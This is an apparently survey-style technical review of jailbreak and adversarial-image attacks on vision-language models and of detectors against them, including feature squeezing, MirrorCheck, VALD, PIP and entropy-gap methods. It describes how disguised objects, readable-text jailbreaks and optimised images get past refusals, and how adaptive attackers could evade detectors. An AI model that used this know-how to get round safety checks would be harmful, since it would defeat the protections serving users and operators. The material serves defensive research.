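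JRS-Rem also worked on requests whose harm was only in the picture, although the researchers had computed its direction from openly harmful requests. On such picture-based requests from HADES, it reduced the success rate from 67.0% to 35.3% on LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 67.7% to 3.6% on InternVL-Chat-19B. The two kinds of jailbreak therefore probably share something at the point where the model starts its answer. This does not refute Zou and colleagues, because a model could reach that point either by failing to detect the harm or by detecting it but not refusing. The three-way separation that Wei and colleagues found would help distinguish these possibilities, but they measured it on openly harmful text.

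"Recognising harm" can also mean either identifying a dangerous object in a picture or treating the request as one to refuse. Llama 4 Scout did only the first with Rashid and colleagues' divided pictures.

### Dangerous words behind a banana

In *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, Azulay and colleagues report a similar gap in preliminary measurements of their object-replacement attack. For Qwen3-VL-32B, they computed a refusal direction from the difference between harmful and harmless prompts, then measured how closely the activations at the end of each prompt aligned with it. In the late layers, the alignment was strongest for harmful text and moderate for pictures that showed the dangerous object. It almost disappeared when the object was replaced.

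The researchers then examined the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B with the logit lens, a method that applies the model's output layer to the activations of earlier layers to show which words score highly there. They gave the model 20 pictures of dangerous objects and 20 altered copies, and asked it to describe the object in one word. Even for the altered copies, words such as "bomb" and "weapon" scored highly in the middle-to-late layers, while the scores of harmless words fell sharply and recovered only in the final layer. When they mapped the scores onto the picture, harmless words scored highest on the substituted object, and dangerous words often scored highest on its surroundings.

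Azulay and colleagues suggest that the model may work out the dangerous meaning too late to trigger a refusal. That is possible, but the refusal signal and the word scores come from different models doing different tasks, so they can't show the order of events in either one. Replacing words in a text-only request also weakened the refusal signal, so the cause may be the disguise and not the image. The signal might also be weak simply because the model was about to comply.

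All of these measurements require the model's weights, so they come from open models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues tested models only up to 19 billion parameters and say they don't know whether their method works on larger ones. A direction found in one model also can't simply be reused in another. The results therefore can't explain why Claude Haiku 4.5 was more vulnerable to ciphers in pictures than to ciphers in text.

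## Why detectors built for classifiers carry over poorly

A company that runs a VLM may want to detect attacked images as well as rely on the model's refusals. Researchers had already built many detectors for attacks on image classifiers. Most check whether the classifier's label stays the same when the image changes slightly, or whether the image looks typical of its label. A VLM produces text instead of a label, so these detectors need a substitute for the label.

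### Comparing predictions before and after simplifying a picture

Making a picture coarser disrupts many of the tiny changes that an attack on a classifier relies on, while a person can still see what the picture shows. In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) used this to detect attacks by running the classifier on the original picture and on a coarser copy, then flagging the picture if the two predictions differed too much.

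One way to simplify a picture is to use fewer colour levels. For handwritten digits, the researchers rounded every pixel to 0 or 1. If an attacker raises a background pixel from 0.1 to 0.4, it still rounds to 0, so the change disappears. Another method, median smoothing, replaces each pixel with the median value in a small window around it, which removes isolated specks.

The detector's score adds up the differences between the two sets of class probabilities:

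score = Σ |pᵢ(original) − pᵢ(simplified)|.

Suppose a classifier with the labels cat, dog and fox looks at an attacked picture of a cat and gives the probabilities (0.10, 0.85, 0.05). For the simplified copy, it gives (0.80, 0.15, 0.05). The score is

0.70 + 0.70 + 0 = 1.4.

The score can range from 0 to 2. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the researchers set the detector to raise an alarm at scores above 1.2128.

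"Feature Squeezing" simplified each image in several ways and scored it by the largest resulting change in the classifier's prediction. It set the detection threshold using only clean images, allowing at most 5% of them to exceed it. The detector then caught 98% of successful attacks on digits and about 85% on CIFAR10 and ImageNet. On ImageNet, it caught more than 90% of the images made by each of Carlini and Wagner's attacks, but only 64% of those made by the basic iterative method, a close relative of PGD.

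The test works best when simplifying a clean picture hardly changes the classifier's prediction. This was true of digits, so their threshold could be as low as 0.0029. On ImageNet, simplifying some clean photographs changed the prediction so much that the threshold had to be about 400 times higher.

### Distances, neighbours and votes

Other detectors look at a classifier's internal features, the numbers it computes just before it chooses a label. Lee and colleagues published a well-known example in 2018. It records the average features μ of each class in the training data and how widely the features vary, which a matrix Σ describes. For a new picture with features z, it computes

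distance² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

for every class and keeps the smallest result. If even the nearest class is far away, the picture is suspicious.

Dividing by the spread matters because attacked images often differ in features that normally vary little. Suppose dogs average 10 on one feature, with a standard deviation of 2, and 0 on another, with a standard deviation of 0.5. An attacked cat image at (9, 3) is only half a standard deviation from the dog average on the first feature, but six on the second. Its squared distance is (1/2)² + (3/0.5)² = 36.25, which puts it about six standard deviations from the dog average overall.

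Detectors that use local dimensionality count how many ordinary examples lie near a new input, and how fast that count grows as the search widens. If the examples lie on a flat sheet, doubling the radius gives about 2² = 4 times as many neighbours, so the local dimension is 2. Attacked images tend to lie where the count grows faster. This measurement uses no label at test time, so the lack of labels in a VLM is less of an obstacle. The defender still needs a collection of ordinary inputs for comparison, and people send VLMs images as varied as receipts and memes.

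Certified smoothing is a defence that can also decline to answer. The software makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, and returns the label that the classifier gives most often. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that no change smaller than

R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

can alter the result of the vote. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ and p₂ are the shares of the two most common labels, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the normal curve. With σ = 0.25 and shares of 90% and 10%, R is about 0.32. A change of 16/255 to every value of a 224 × 224 picture is about 76 times as large.

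### What happens when the answer is a sentence

Kao, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Great Contradiction Showdown*, argue that detectors that rely on label consistency or class boundaries are less suited to VLMs. An attack on a VLM can aim for any of a huge number of texts, and can change an answer's meaning while leaving it grammatical and natural. Qi and colleagues had made a related point about defences that assume a fixed set of classes. Neither argument includes a measurement of how much worse the detectors perform on VLMs.

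In an invented example of the problem, a user gives a model a photograph of a bicycle with a flat front tyre and asks what condition the bicycle is in. The detection software makes five slightly different copies of the photograph and sends each to the model. It does the same with a second version of the photograph, which a seller has altered so that the model praises the bicycle.

| Copy | Answer for the clean photograph | Answer for the steered photograph |
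|---|---|---|
| 1 | The bicycle has a flat front tyre. | The bicycle is in excellent condition. |
| 2 | Its front tyre looks flat. | The bicycle is in excellent condition. |
| 3 | The front wheel needs air. | The bicycle is in excellent condition. |
| 4 | It seems fine apart from a flat tyre at the front. | The bicycle is in excellent condition. |
| 5 | One tyre is flat, so it isn't ready to ride. | The bicycle is in excellent condition. |

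The five answers for each photograph make ten pairs. No pairs match for the clean photograph, and all ten match for the steered one. A detector that flags a photograph when its answers differ therefore raises a false alarm on the clean photograph and misses the attack. Changing the threshold doesn't help, because any setting that flags the steered photograph also flags the clean one.

A majority vote does no better. No answer wins for the clean photograph because the answers all differ, while the false answer about the steered photograph wins unanimously. Smoothing would then certify that small changes to the picture cannot change that false answer.

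Exact repeats become rare as answers get longer. If the model has a 90% chance of choosing the same token at each step, it repeats a 30-token answer about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰). If the two most common answers have shares of 4% and 3%, then with the same noise as before, R falls from 0.32 to about 0.016. The defender would need thousands of answers per picture to be reasonably sure which of the two is more common.

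Xu and colleagues compared a classifier's class probabilities before and after simplifying the picture. A defender could do the same with PaliGemma's answer at a red light, because the model was choosing between two tokens, "stop" and "go". In a longer answer, the comparison also picks up harmless changes in wording. If the probabilities of opening with "The", "A" and anything else go from (0.85, 0.10, 0.05) to (0.15, 0.80, 0.05), the absolute differences add up to a score of 1.4 out of a possible 2, but the answer may mean the same thing.

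### How steady VLMs are on clean pictures

The clean half of the bicycle example assumed that a VLM's wording changes when the picture changes a little. In *MM-R3*, Chou, Chandhok and colleagues (2024) measured something close to this. They restyled each of 1,332 photographs of indoor and outdoor places in four ways, such as turning it into a mosaic or making it greyscale. They asked nine VLMs to describe the place in two sentences, then used a language model's sentence vectors to score how similar the answers were. A pair counted as consistent if it scored above 0.7.

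As a control, they also sent the same pictures and questions several times. The table gives the percentage of consistent answers for five of the models.

| Model | Identical pictures | Restyled pictures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.7 | 79.6 |
| GPT-4V | 97.7 | 52.6 |
| Gemini | 75.9 | 53.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 100.0 | 50.1 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 77.3 | 23.1 |

LLaVA-1.5 scored 100% on identical pictures because the researchers had it always pick the most likely token. Its answers still diverged when the pictures differed, so removing randomness from its choices doesn't remove the inconsistency.

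These figures already measure similarity of meaning, which is more forgiving than an exact match. A detector that flagged every pair of answers with a similarity below 0.7 would flag about a fifth of the clean pairs from GPT-4o and half of those from LLaVA-1.5. Xu and colleagues aimed for a false alarm rate of 5%, but even that can be too high when attacks are rare. If 100 of every 100,000 pictures are attacks, a detector that catches 86% of them with a 5% false alarm rate produces 86 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones.

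The restyling test probably overstates the problem, though. Turning a photograph into a mosaic changes it far more than rounding its colours does. Chou and colleagues chose unusual styles because VLMs' training may have included ordinary image alterations. People who checked 300 of the restyled images judged that 86% kept the meaning of the original, so a different answer was sometimes correct. The models tested are from 2024 or earlier, and GPT-4o was already much more consistent than GPT-4V. A defender would need to measure the false alarm rate on the current model, with the alterations the detector uses.

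### Feature squeezing on real VLMs

In *MirrorCheck*, Fares, Ziu and colleagues (2024) adapted feature squeezing to VLMs by comparing a picture's caption with the caption of a simplified copy. On sets of 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked images, the adapted detector's accuracy ranged from 51% to 65% across eight combinations of model and attack, compared with 50% for guessing. The original detector's results for ImageNet classifiers would correspond to about 90% accuracy on an equal mix of clean and attacked images.

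This result supports the claim that feature squeezing carries over poorly, but it comes from only one experiment. Fares and colleagues adapted the method as a baseline for their own detector, so they had little reason to tune it carefully. The attacks also differed from those Xu and colleagues had used. Because the attacks were meant to change captions or answers about a picture, the test provides little evidence about jailbreaks.

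The accuracy figure also doesn't show whether text output caused the detector to fail. Captions of clean pictures may have changed too much, as in the bicycle example, or the attacks may have survived simplification, in which case the detector would have missed them on a classifier too. A better experiment would attack a CLIP encoder and test the detector with that encoder used both as a classifier with a fixed list of labels and as the encoder of a VLM. If detection differed on the same pictures with the same simplification, that would be much stronger evidence that the form of the output matters.

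Other classifier defences did better on at least some attacks in the same test. MagNet flags pictures that are badly reconstructed by a network trained to reconstruct clean photographs. Its accuracy reached 85% in two of the combinations but was only 51% on MiniGPT-4. DiffPure, which uses an image generator to clean up pictures, ranged from 62% to 83%. Methods that rely on what natural pictures look like may therefore carry over to VLMs better than a comparison of outputs does.

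### Comparing meanings

Comparing the meanings of the answers can prevent the false alarm on the clean bicycle, but the detector will still miss the steered photograph. All five answers about the clean bicycle describe a flat tyre, so they would count as consistent under a good measure of meaning. The five answers about the steered photograph are also consistent with each other, so the detector would not flag them.

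Comparing meanings can catch the attack if altering the picture breaks it. Suppose copies 2 and 4 of the steered photograph produce differently worded answers about a flat tyre, while the other three still produce the seller's sentence. Only four of the ten pairs agree in meaning, compared with all ten for the clean photograph, so the detector can tell the two photographs apart. Exact matching still gets it wrong, because three pairs from the steered photograph match word for word and none from the clean one do.

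In the test by Fares and colleagues, JailGuard, a detector that compares a language model's answers to altered copies of its input, scored between 79% and 89%. This is some evidence that inconsistent answers can be a useful sign of an attack on a VLM, even though the adapted version of feature squeezing did poorly.

Measuring meaning is harder than comparing labels, however. Chou and colleagues report a similarity of only 0.544 between "person" and "baseball player", so two correct answers about the same picture could fall below their threshold simply because one is more specific. A steered caption could also pass as similar to the honest one, since the two captions of the kettle shared nearly all their words. The detector has to ignore most differences in wording but flag the one that would mislead the user.

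Comparing answers is simpler for jailbreaks, because the defender can sort them into refusals and attempts to comply. If the model complies with the original picture but refuses most of the altered copies, something in the picture probably weakened its refusal. With only two labels, the defender can again take a vote across the copies. Kao and colleagues mention SmoothLLM, a defence for text models that randomly changes copies of a prompt and combines the results.

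A smoothing guarantee could also apply to such a vote. The proof works for any system that assigns a picture one of a fixed set of labels, and a VLM followed by a judge that labels its answer "harmful" or "harmless" is such a system. The guarantee would cover only small changes to the picture, and it would apply to the judge's verdict even when that verdict is wrong. It would not help against the bicycle seller, because the judge would label the VLM's false answer harmless. The defender would instead have to ask a question with a fixed set of answers, such as whether either tyre is flat, and would need to know in advance which question to ask.

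### Messages that survive the alterations

All these tests work only if the attack is more fragile than the picture's real content, but in a readable image the attack is part of that content. A request in black letters on a white background survives rounding to two colours almost perfectly, and the model can still read it after mild blurring or noise. The model therefore tends to respond the same way to every copy, whether it refuses or complies.

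Feature squeezing was designed to detect perturbations that make a model misread an image, not jailbreaks written as text in the image, which the model reads correctly. Detectors that measure how far an image is from typical images have a similar problem, because a page of text is an ordinary input for a VLM.

Some readable attacks are more fragile. Rounding the colours can erase very faint text, which would change the model's answer. The instructions in Trail of Bits' pictures appeared only after particular software had shrunk the images, so comparing answers at several sizes might also expose them.

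An optimised image can also keep working after it is altered. Cui and colleagues designed UltraBreak to withstand shifting, rotation and resizing so that it would transfer between models, which should also make it harder to detect by comparing altered copies of the image.

### Attackers who know about the detector

Classifier detectors had serious weaknesses before anyone tried them on VLMs. Xu and colleagues tested feature squeezing against attacks made without knowledge of the detector. They thought the method would make an adaptive attack considerably harder, but said they could not guarantee that one would fail. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review of the field, also describes the method as powerful against attackers who do not adapt.

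*Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) reports that existing attacks could readily get past the combined detector once they were made stronger, with little visible distortion. The earlier example with three labels shows why this can work. Suppose a stronger attack makes the classifier give (0.02, 0.97, 0.01) for the original picture, and simplification only weakens this to (0.10, 0.85, 0.05). The score is

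0.08 + 0.12 + 0.04 = 0.24,

far below the threshold of 1.2128. The classifier is wrong both times, and the detector treats its agreement as a sign that the picture is clean.

An adaptive attacker can also add the detector's score to the loss and optimise for an image that fools the model while keeping the score low. Rounding the colours interferes with the gradient, but the attacker can replace it with a smooth approximation, as Rando and colleagues did with Chameleon.

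Feature squeezing, a typical detector built for classifiers, simplifies an image and checks whether the model's prediction changes. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detectors in 2017, and in 2020 Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke more published defences with attacks designed for each one. These attacks were on classifiers, so much of the detectors' weakness has nothing to do with text. Even a detector that perfectly compared the meanings of a vision-language model's answers could fail against an attacker who optimised the image to keep those answers consistent.

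Kao and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Tramèr from 2022, which shows that a strong detector would be nearly as hard to build as a robust classifier. Suppose a system accepts every clean picture with the correct label, and either rejects or correctly labels every picture within a distance ε of it. If an attacker changes a picture by at most ε/2, a defender can search everything within ε/2 of the changed picture for one the system accepts. The search must succeed because the clean original is in that region. Any picture it finds is within ε of the original, so the system must have labeled it correctly. The detector and the search together therefore form a classifier that resists changes of up to ε/2, although the search would take far too long in practice.

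The proof requires a clean original close to the attacked picture, so it is relevant to prompt injection that hides a small change in a photograph. A jailbreaking user can send coloured static with no clean original nearby, and the theorem does not rule out an easy way to detect that.

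## Detectors built for vision-language models, and how they were tested

Some detectors designed for VLMs compare the meanings of the model's answers, others use the model's internal values, and one examines only the image. Many catch most of the attacks their developers tested, but those attacks mostly tried to make the model write wrong captions. The detectors' false alarm rates are also a bigger problem than they first appear.

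### Redrawing the picture from its caption

MirrorCheck, by Fares and colleagues, tests whether a VLM's caption fits the image. The VLM describes the image, and an image generator such as Stable Diffusion creates a new picture from that description. An encoder converts both pictures into vectors, and MirrorCheck flags the original image if their cosine similarity is too low. For example, if an altered photograph of a dog makes the VLM describe a red bus, the generator produces a picture of a bus, which looks nothing like the photograph.

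Fares and colleagues also tested a simpler method that compares the caption directly with the original picture, using CLIP to score how well the two match. On equal numbers of clean and attacked images, it was right only 51% to 62% of the time. A likely reason is that models like CLIP often treat a sentence as a loose collection of words and miss how the objects relate to each other.

The basic version of MirrorCheck caught 83% to 90% of attacked images and raised false alarms on 10% to 17% of clean ones when tested on four early models with attacks optimised on other models. The researchers set the detection threshold where the gap between these two rates was largest, which requires examples of the attack. A defender facing a new attack wouldn't have those examples.

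The detector's accuracy also depends on its encoder. With one encoder, on a model called UniDiffuser, it flagged 37% of attacked images and 64% of clean ones, which is worse than guessing. Fares and colleagues warn that the detector may work poorly when it relies on the same encoder the attacker used. If an attacker has altered a dog photograph so that this encoder represents it as a bus, the photograph will also match the redrawn bus.

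Their stronger version therefore picks encoders and an image generator at random for each picture, and adds a little noise to the encoders' weights. Its accuracy was 90% to 99% on the four early models, but 85% on LLaVA, 81% on OpenFlamingo and 67% on MiniGPT-4. The paper claims that MirrorCheck consistently beats other methods, but JailGuard matched it on LLaVA and did better on OpenFlamingo (87%) and MiniGPT-4 (85%).

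The full process takes about 15 seconds per image, compared with 0.2 seconds for the caption alone. Using fewer drawing steps shortens the full process to 1.2 seconds but makes detection slightly worse.

Fares and colleagues also ran adaptive attacks. In the main test, on ten pairs of images, the detector's accuracy ranged from 71% with one encoder to 99% with ten. In a second test, accuracy ranged from 50% to 90%, depending on how many encoders the detector used and how many of them the attacker knew. When the attacker knew all five encoders, accuracy was 75%, or 85% with the added noise. Every figure in that test is a multiple of five percentage points, which fits a sample of about 20 images, so the differences between settings could easily be due to chance. Adapting the images to evade the detector also made them worse at producing the attacker's caption.

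MirrorCheck is best suited to attacks that make the VLM describe an entirely different scene. If a seller alters a photograph so that the VLM calls a kettle's cracked lid sturdy, the image generated from that description still shows a red kettle and differs from the photograph only in a small detail. A slanted opinion about a pizza changes the generated image even less. Jailbreaks pose a different problem because the VLM's output may be a list of instructions, which doesn't describe the picture. A defender could ask the model for a separate caption, but an image that weakens refusals may leave the caption accurate.

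### Comparing answers about altered copies

JailGuard sends the VLM several altered copies of an input and measures how much the answers disagree. Kadvil and colleagues describe the calculation. A small language model turns each answer into a vector, and the software computes the similarity of every pair of answers. Each answer then has a row of similarities, which the software divides by its sum so that the row adds up to 1. It compares two rows, Qᵢ and Qⱼ, with the formula

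divergence = Σ Qᵢ(k) × log [Qᵢ(k) / Qⱼ(k)],

and raises an alarm if any pair of rows has a divergence above a threshold.

Suppose a model gives three answers about a photograph of a bicycle. Two mention a flat tyre and have a similarity of 0.9 to each other. The third praises the bicycle and has a similarity of 0.1 to each of the others. Each answer has a similarity of 1 to itself, so the rows of the similarity matrix are (1, 0.9, 0.1), (0.9, 1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, 1). Dividing each row by its sum gives (0.50, 0.45, 0.05), (0.45, 0.50, 0.05) and (0.08, 0.08, 0.83). The divergence between the two answers that mention the tyre is about 0.005, while the divergence from the first of them to the third answer is about 1.5.

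Generating an answer for every copy is slow, and most pictures are harmless. Kadvil and colleagues designed VALD to avoid that work where possible:

1. The software makes ten copies of the picture using light cropping, masked pixels, blur and JPEG compression. The vision encoder turns the picture and its copies into vectors. If the vectors are similar enough, the VLM answers as usual.
2. Otherwise, the VLM answers once for the original picture and once for each copy.
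3. JailGuard's calculation compares these answers. If they agree, the user receives the original answer.
4. If they disagree, a larger language model reads all the answers, keeps what most of them have in common and writes a new one.

The researchers tested VALD on LLaVA-1.5-7B, MiniGPT-v2 and Qwen3-VL-4B, using three attacks that replace the content of a caption. It detected 91.2% to 99.9% of attacked images, with false alarms on 4.0% to 7.0% of clean ones. The lowest detection rate and the highest false alarm rate were both on Qwen3-VL. The attacks that VALD missed on this model had probably barely changed the caption, because applying the full defence to every image hardly improved the captions.

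A picture that passes the first check takes 1.9 seconds, compared with 1.8 seconds without a defence. One that goes through all four stages takes 22.9 seconds. The average was 3.8 seconds when 95% of pictures were clean.

These figures depend on the pictures resembling those used to set the thresholds. VALD raised more false alarms on photographs from another collection. The method can also repeat a mistake that the VLM makes on most of the altered copies. In one example, the VLM reported three motorcycles for most of the altered copies of a picture of two, and the final caption contained the same error.

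Kadvil and colleagues did not test an attack designed to defeat VALD, but one of their results suggests how such an attack might succeed. With cropped copies alone, VALD did not help against M-Attack, which also relies on random crops. The average similarity between LLaVA's captions and human ones was 0.359 with the defence and 0.360 without it, compared with 0.722 for clean pictures. The full mixture of alterations raised the similarity to 0.673, but an attacker who knew about the mixture might be able to prepare for that too.

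### Signals from inside the model

*PIP* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) detects attacks by asking the model a question unrelated to the user's request, such as "Is there a clock?" The detector uses the model's attention, the weights that determine how strongly each position in the input influences the next word, and ignores the answer. Yes/no questions about clean pictures produced a fairly regular pattern of attention to the image, which attacked pictures disturbed.

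In the main model studied, InstructBLIP with Vicuna-7B, a picture occupies 32 positions in a language model with 32 layers. For each position and layer, the detector records the strongest attention from the first word of the answer to that position, which gives 32 × 32 = 1,024 numbers. A linear classifier, trained on 5,000 clean photographs and 5,000 attacked versions of them, uses these numbers to decide whether the picture has been attacked.

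PIP detected 96.5% of attacked images when the attack was the kind used in training, with false alarms on about 1% of clean images. It detected every image from an attack aimed only at the vision encoder, but the reported false alarm rate rose to 10%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the increase to the difference between the two attacks, which can't fully explain it. False alarms come from clean images, so changing the attack should not affect them if the detector and the clean images stay the same. The rate was also about 10% when PIP was tested on ImageNet photographs instead of the training collection, which is easier to understand because the clean images were different.

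Smaller changes to the pixels were harder to detect. PIP caught 98.5% of attacks at 16/255 and 82.8% at 4/255, but only 38.2% at 2/255. It caught at least 98% of 200 attacked images that other researchers had made without access to the model, and raised false alarms on 4% to 11% of clean images.

PIP needs only one extra pass through the model, so it takes much less computation than redrawing the picture. But it requires access to the attention values, and each model needs its own detector. The researchers tested only BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, and reported no adaptive attack.

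*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) presents a detector that uses CLIP-style models, which score how well an image matches a text but don't write answers. The detector compares a picture with a fixed set of general phrases in seven categories and reduces the scores to 43 numbers. These measure how strongly each category matches, whether related phrases receive similar scores, how far the scores are from those of clean pictures, and how much the scores change after a slight shift, blur or change in contrast. A small neural network then uses the numbers to classify the picture as clean or adversarial.

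The researchers report most results as the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the detector scores a random attacked image higher than a random clean one. Guessing gives 50%. The AUC was 91% to nearly 100% when the detector had trained on the same type of attack, and 90% to nearly 100% when it had trained only on PGD.

A detector with a high AUC can still miss many attacks at the low false alarm rates needed in a product. In one test, a reduced version of the detector had an AUC of 94.7% and the full version 98.7%, but with false alarms limited to 5%, the reduced version caught 74.1% of attacks and the full version 92.9%. On some of the attacks on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, simply checking the model's confidence gave a higher AUC than the more elaborate detector.

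Attacks designed with the detector in mind lowered its AUC to between 76.9% and 86.0%. Four older detectors based on distances between image vectors did worse under the same attacks, at 61.7% to 78.4%. Vashagh and Razavi-Far measured about 30 milliseconds per image for the full detector, compared with 6 for the confidence check. All their attacks aimed to change which class name CLIP matched to the picture, so the results don't show whether the detector would flag an image that weakens a VLM's refusals even though the VLM describes it correctly.

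### Pictures with uneven detail

Kao and colleagues' entropy-gap detector runs without the VLM. It looks for pictures in which one part contains much more visual detail than another, as often happens when an attacker adds text to a generated scene.

Entropy measures how varied the brightness values are:

entropy = − Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where p(x) is the share of pixels with brightness x. A plain white area has an entropy of 0. An area of text that is 90% white and 10% black has an entropy of about 0.47, while a photograph might have one near 7. If one half of a picture contains the text and the other the photograph, the gap is about 6.5.

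The detector doesn't know where any text might be, so it divides the picture in two several times and keeps the largest gap. A simple classifier then decides whether the gap is suspicious. Kao and colleagues prove a detection guarantee with confidence 1 − δ for

K = log(1/δ) / α

divisions, rounded up, if the attacker changed at least a share α of the picture. For 95% confidence and a change to one fifth of the picture, 15 divisions are enough. The guarantee doesn't limit false alarms, though. A clean photograph of a plain sky above a forest is uneven too.

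The test compared jailbreak images with 150 ordinary photographs from ImageNet. The AUC was 96% to 99% for HADES images and 79% to 96% for MM-SafetyBench images, depending on the subject. The main results don't include a false alarm rate. ImageNet photographs are also an easy comparison, because users send VLMs slides, memes and screenshots too, many of which combine text and pictures in the same way as the attacks.

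The researchers say that their method is mainly for HADES and MM-SafetyBench and that many techniques could evade it. They also left out pictures with ordinary noise. To demonstrate evasion, they made their own less conspicuous jailbreak images. The detector's AUC on these was 45% to 62%, about the same as guessing. On Gemini, the images succeeded 17% of the time, compared with 25% for HADES, so avoiding detection made the attack somewhat less effective. On GPT-4o, both succeeded only about 1% of the time.

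The detector needs only simple arithmetic on the pixels, an advantage over methods that run a large model. It could be a useful first check for these particular attacks, but it doesn't recognise readable jailbreaks in general.

### Cleaning the picture instead of judging it

Purification tries to remove an attack without first deciding whether there is one. DiffPure, for example, adds random noise to a picture and then uses an image generator to remove the noise. The generator has learned what natural pictures look like, so it tends to restore the scene without the attacker's perturbation.

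Qi and colleagues tried DiffPure on their jailbreak images for MiniGPT-4. For the image whose pixels could be changed without limit, the share of toxic outputs fell from 66.0% to 31.0%. The share was 34.8% with an ordinary picture, so the attack had lost essentially all of its effect. Purification can only restore the model's usual behaviour, so almost a third of the outputs were still toxic.

Cleaning every picture avoids the need for an alarm threshold, but it can damage harmless pictures, for instance by blurring small print. It also doesn't solve the problem of harmful requests written in the picture, because a generator that preserves writing well enough for ordinary users will usually preserve those requests too.

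CIDER, one of the methods Fares and colleagues used for comparison, detects attacks by checking how well the text and image match before and after purification. Its accuracy on their attacks was 77% to 87%, and it was among the best methods on MiniGPT-4, where MirrorCheck did poorly.

VALD's final stage corrects the answer instead of the picture. On LLaVA, the strongest attack in Kadvil and colleagues' tests reduced the caption score from 0.722 to 0.268, and VALD raised it to 0.716. A LLaVA with an encoder trained to resist attacks scored 0.570 under the same attack and 0.672 on clean pictures. This comparison puts the encoder at a disadvantage, because it was trained on changes of up to 4/255 and the attack used 16/255. Under an 8/255 attack, the LLaVA with that encoder scored 0.617, still well below VALD's 0.726.

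### The attacks missing from the tests

The table shows what the attacks in each study were meant to achieve. The false alarm rates come from different pictures and thresholds, so they can't be used to rank the detectors fairly.

| Detector | Aim of the attacks | False alarms | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MirrorCheck | Wrong captions, answers or labels | 10–17% (basic version) | Yes, in small tests |
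| VALD | Wrong captions | 4–7% | No |
| PIP | Wrong answers | 1–11% | No |
| Response profiles | Wrong labels | 5% (fixed in one test) | Yes |
| Entropy gap | Jailbreaks with text in the image | Not in the main results | Less conspicuous images |

Four of the five studies used attacks that made a model misinterpret a picture. Only Kao and colleagues tested jailbreaks, and those jailbreaks contained readable text. None of the five tested an optimised image like Qi and colleagues' panda, which stops a model from refusing but contains no readable request.

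MirrorCheck and PIP were not mainly studied against jailbreaks, although Kadvil and colleagues cite both when they write that earlier detectors were. JailGuard's developers designed it for hostile prompts, but Fares and colleagues and Kadvil and colleagues tested it on attacks that cause wrong captions. Wei and colleagues used jailbreaks to test their method, which corrects shifts in a model's activations. It changes how the model responds but doesn't raise an alarm.

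A detector that catches images designed to cause wrong captions may still miss jailbreaks. PIP's classifier learned to recognise disturbed attention, and an optimised jailbreak image might disturb attention in the same way or not at all. These methods have even less to detect when the image contains a request written as readable text. MirrorCheck can redraw a page of instructions from a correct description, so the new image may match the original. VALD will probably treat the page as clean because its altered copies remain legible.

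Several studies also don't test adaptive attacks. A jailbreaking user can send many pictures and learn which ones the system blocks, even without access to the detector's code, while a third party who plants an image on a website may have only one chance with each victim. A detector that an adaptive attacker can eventually defeat could therefore still be useful against some injections, but its detection rate on non-adaptive attacks would poorly predict how well it stops a persistent user.

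### When attacks are rare

Most tests use equal numbers of clean and attacked images, but a public service probably receives far more clean ones. Suppose one image in 10,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 95% of attacks with false alarms on 1% of clean images. A million images include 100 attacks and 999,900 clean pictures. The detector catches 95 attacks and raises 9,999 false alarms, so the share of alarms that are real is

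95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.94%.

More than 99% of alarms are false, so a service that blocked every flagged image would reject about 105 harmless images for each attack it stopped.

VALD shows the same effect in a real test. On LLaVA, about 96% of its alarms were correct when half the pictures were attacked, but only about 57% were correct when 5% were attacked. In the second case, a thousand pictures would include 50 attacks and 950 clean pictures. VALD catches all 50 attacks but also wrongly flags 4% of the clean pictures, which is 38, so 50 of its 88 alarms are correct.

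Accuracy can hide this problem because, when 99.9% of images are clean, a detector that called every image clean would be 99.9% accurate and catch no attacks. Fares and colleagues report that MirrorCheck's overall performance improved as the share of clean images rose from 50% to 99.9%, and conclude that it remains reliable, but the accuracy of a detector that misses every attack would also improve.

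For half the alarms to be real in the example with one attack in 10,000, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.0095%, or one in 10,500 clean pictures. The tests of MirrorCheck, VALD and PIP used 1,000 clean pictures at a time. Even if a detector raised no false alarms on 1,000 pictures, its actual false alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 0.3%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.0095%, a tester would have to run the detector on about 31,500 clean pictures without a false alarm.

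Requiring several checks to agree reduces false alarms less than one might expect. When Zhang and colleagues required three questions to agree, PIP's false alarm rate on ImageNet photographs fell from about 10% with one question to about 5.7%. If the three questions each had a 10% rate and made independent mistakes, all three would be wrong together on only 0.1% of clean pictures. The same unusual photographs seem to cause false alarms on all three questions.

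How much a false alarm matters depends on what happens after it. In VALD, a false alarm adds about 21 seconds of computation and usually leaves the caption just as accurate. A false alarm that blocks a request or suspends an account is much worse for the user. A service could reserve stronger action for accounts that trigger many alarms, since jailbreakers often try repeatedly, but it would have to allow for harmless users who regularly send unusual pictures.

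### Filters that read the answer

An output filter is a separate model that checks the VLM's answer, often together with the request, and blocks the answer if it is harmful. It can stop instructions for making a weapon whether the attack used coloured static, a picture cut into pieces or a banana standing in for a bomb. Harmful content is usually easier to recognise in the answer than in a disguised request, because the user needs to understand the answer.

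Output filters also make errors, and the judges used in jailbreak studies show how hard ambiguous answers can be to classify. False alarms are a problem here too, because attacks are rare. A filter that blocks 1% of harmless answers would wrongly block nearly 10,000 in the example above, even if it caught every jailbreak. A filter that reads only the answer may also miss harm that depends on the picture, such as advice to combine "the two bottles on the left".

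As Kadvil and colleagues point out, defences focused on harmful content miss harmless-looking answers that are wrong, such as a caption that leaves out a crack. To recognise the attack, a filter would need information about what the picture shows or what the model would have said without the alteration. Comparing answers about altered copies of the picture can sometimes provide that information, so a detector such as VALD could catch attacks that an output filter misses.

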